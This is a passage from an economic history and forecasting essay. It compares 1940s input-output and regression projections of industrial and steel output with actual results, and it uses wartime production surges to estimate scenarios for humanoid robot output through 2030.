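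| Source | Output in 1950 (1939 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Actual output | 201 |
| Input-output, consumption-led | 186 |
| Input-output, investment-led | 229 |
| Regression, 86% growth in national output | 213 |
| Regression, 79% growth | 200 |

The two input-output versions missed by 7% and 14%, and one of the regressions was almost exact. Across 28 industries, weighted by size, the average input-output error was about 30% of 1939 output, compared with 14–22% for the regressions. When every industry was weighted equally, the two methods were about equally accurate. Barnett cautioned that the Bureau had intended its versions as extremes, not forecasts. He thought better estimates of final demand might matter at least as much as a better input-output table.

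Some of the largest errors were in industries whose customers switched fuels. The Bureau projected an index of 174–177 for coal, but the actual figure was 119. For gas and electricity, it projected 183–193, but the actual figure was 249. Its economists had allowed for railways switching from coal to diesel, but not for the full extent of switching elsewhere. A table of fixed recipes can't predict such switching, and by 1950 the recipes were eleven years old.

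Simple regressions can also fail badly. Boschan (1954), in *Productive Capacity, Industrial Production, and Steel Requirements*, fitted steel output to total industrial output for 1919–40. Extended to 1947–51, the fit gives an average of 118.4 million tons a year, 31% above the actual 90.7 million. Industries that use a lot of steel, such as machinery, shrink more than others in a slump and recover more afterwards, so data from the Depression exaggerate how much steel long-run growth needs. Boschan separated these short-run swings from long-run growth and found that each point on the industrial index added 0.86 million tons of steel output in the short run but only 0.38 million in the long run. The long-run figure gives about 90 million tons a year for the postwar period if industry was using its capacity at a normal rate.

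The Bureau's 1945 forecast still got the direction right. It predicted that peacetime would need more steel than the war had, when some industry spokesmen expected the opposite. The Korean War doesn't explain the result, because steel output had already reached a yearly rate of over 99 million tons by the end of April 1950, according to the BEA, and the war began in June. The table was most useful to a checker for identifying which peacetime products would need steel. It is safer to expect an error of 10% or more than one of 1%.

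### What sudden demand did to production

Past build-outs can also provide growth rates directly. Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a product, and compared how fast output grew before and after. In this table, 2 means that output doubled in a year, and the last column divides the second figure by the first:

| Case | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Ratio |
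|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Drones steered by video, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, excluding rubber and drones, and apply it to robots. Their surge scenario starts from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, with output already growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that growth rate by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5- to 5.5-fold growth a year. After three years at those rates, output reaches 9 to 34 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, which they round to 10 to 30 million. Without the surge, it would be 3.2 million.

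The choice of cases greatly affects the range because the ratio compounds over three years. Including the drones would lower the bottom to about 5 million, and including rubber would raise the top to over 300 million.

A surge also seems unlikely to multiply whatever growth rate an industry already has. Apart from American tanks, none of these products was growing by more than about a third a year beforehand, so they had more room to speed up than humanoids do. No product in the table grew 5.5-fold in a year. If humanoid output instead grew at the rates these industries reached, it would be between 0.5 million and 20 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière's separate study of parts and factories found 5 to 10 million plausible, which is within that range.

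Governments were the main buyers in most of these cases, and in the Second World War they could order car factories to make weapons. Robot makers would have to persuade suppliers with money. But the market for a robot that could do most manual work might be far larger than the market for any weapon. Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to robot production. The choice of cases probably favours fast build-outs, since people remember the industries that expanded in time.

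One product can also grow faster than a whole economy by taking metal and workers from other products. Total American munitions output grew 1.78-fold between 1942 and 1943, equivalent to doubling in 14 months, and even that growth took resources from civilian industry. In a scenario where mines, chip plants and robot factories all expand together, this rate may be a better guide than the growth rate of tank or fighter production.

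### When new capacity changes the answer

The metal shortages of 1942 suggest that a check based on existing capacity is most reliable until new plants can open. The Board's economists were right that summer that orders exceeded supply. But assuming the same limits through 1943 would have been too pessimistic, because by the end of that year the mills could make more metal than the war needed. Part of the change came from the cut in orders, so the case doesn't measure how much new capacity alone achieved.

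Peacetime shortages can end in a similar way. In the 2000s, a shortage of polysilicon, the refined silicon in most solar cells, appeared to limit solar power. High prices encouraged refiners to build more plants and cell makers to use less silicon in each panel. Once the new plants opened, the price collapsed and solar power kept growing. Unlike the American metal mills, the refiners still had rising demand when the shortage ended.

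New capacity doesn't always arrive quickly. Synthetic rubber took four years. Forecasts several years ahead can also be too optimistic. In 1939, a board of businessmen told President Roosevelt that the United States had enough steel and aluminium capacity for any war, and within three years the government was rationing both. The board had underestimated demand, as the Bureau did when it projected too little electricity for 1950.

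These cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they support treating a limit set by component supply as temporary. Today's reducer supply is a reasonable limit on humanoid production for about as long as it takes to order and install grinding machines and train people to use them.
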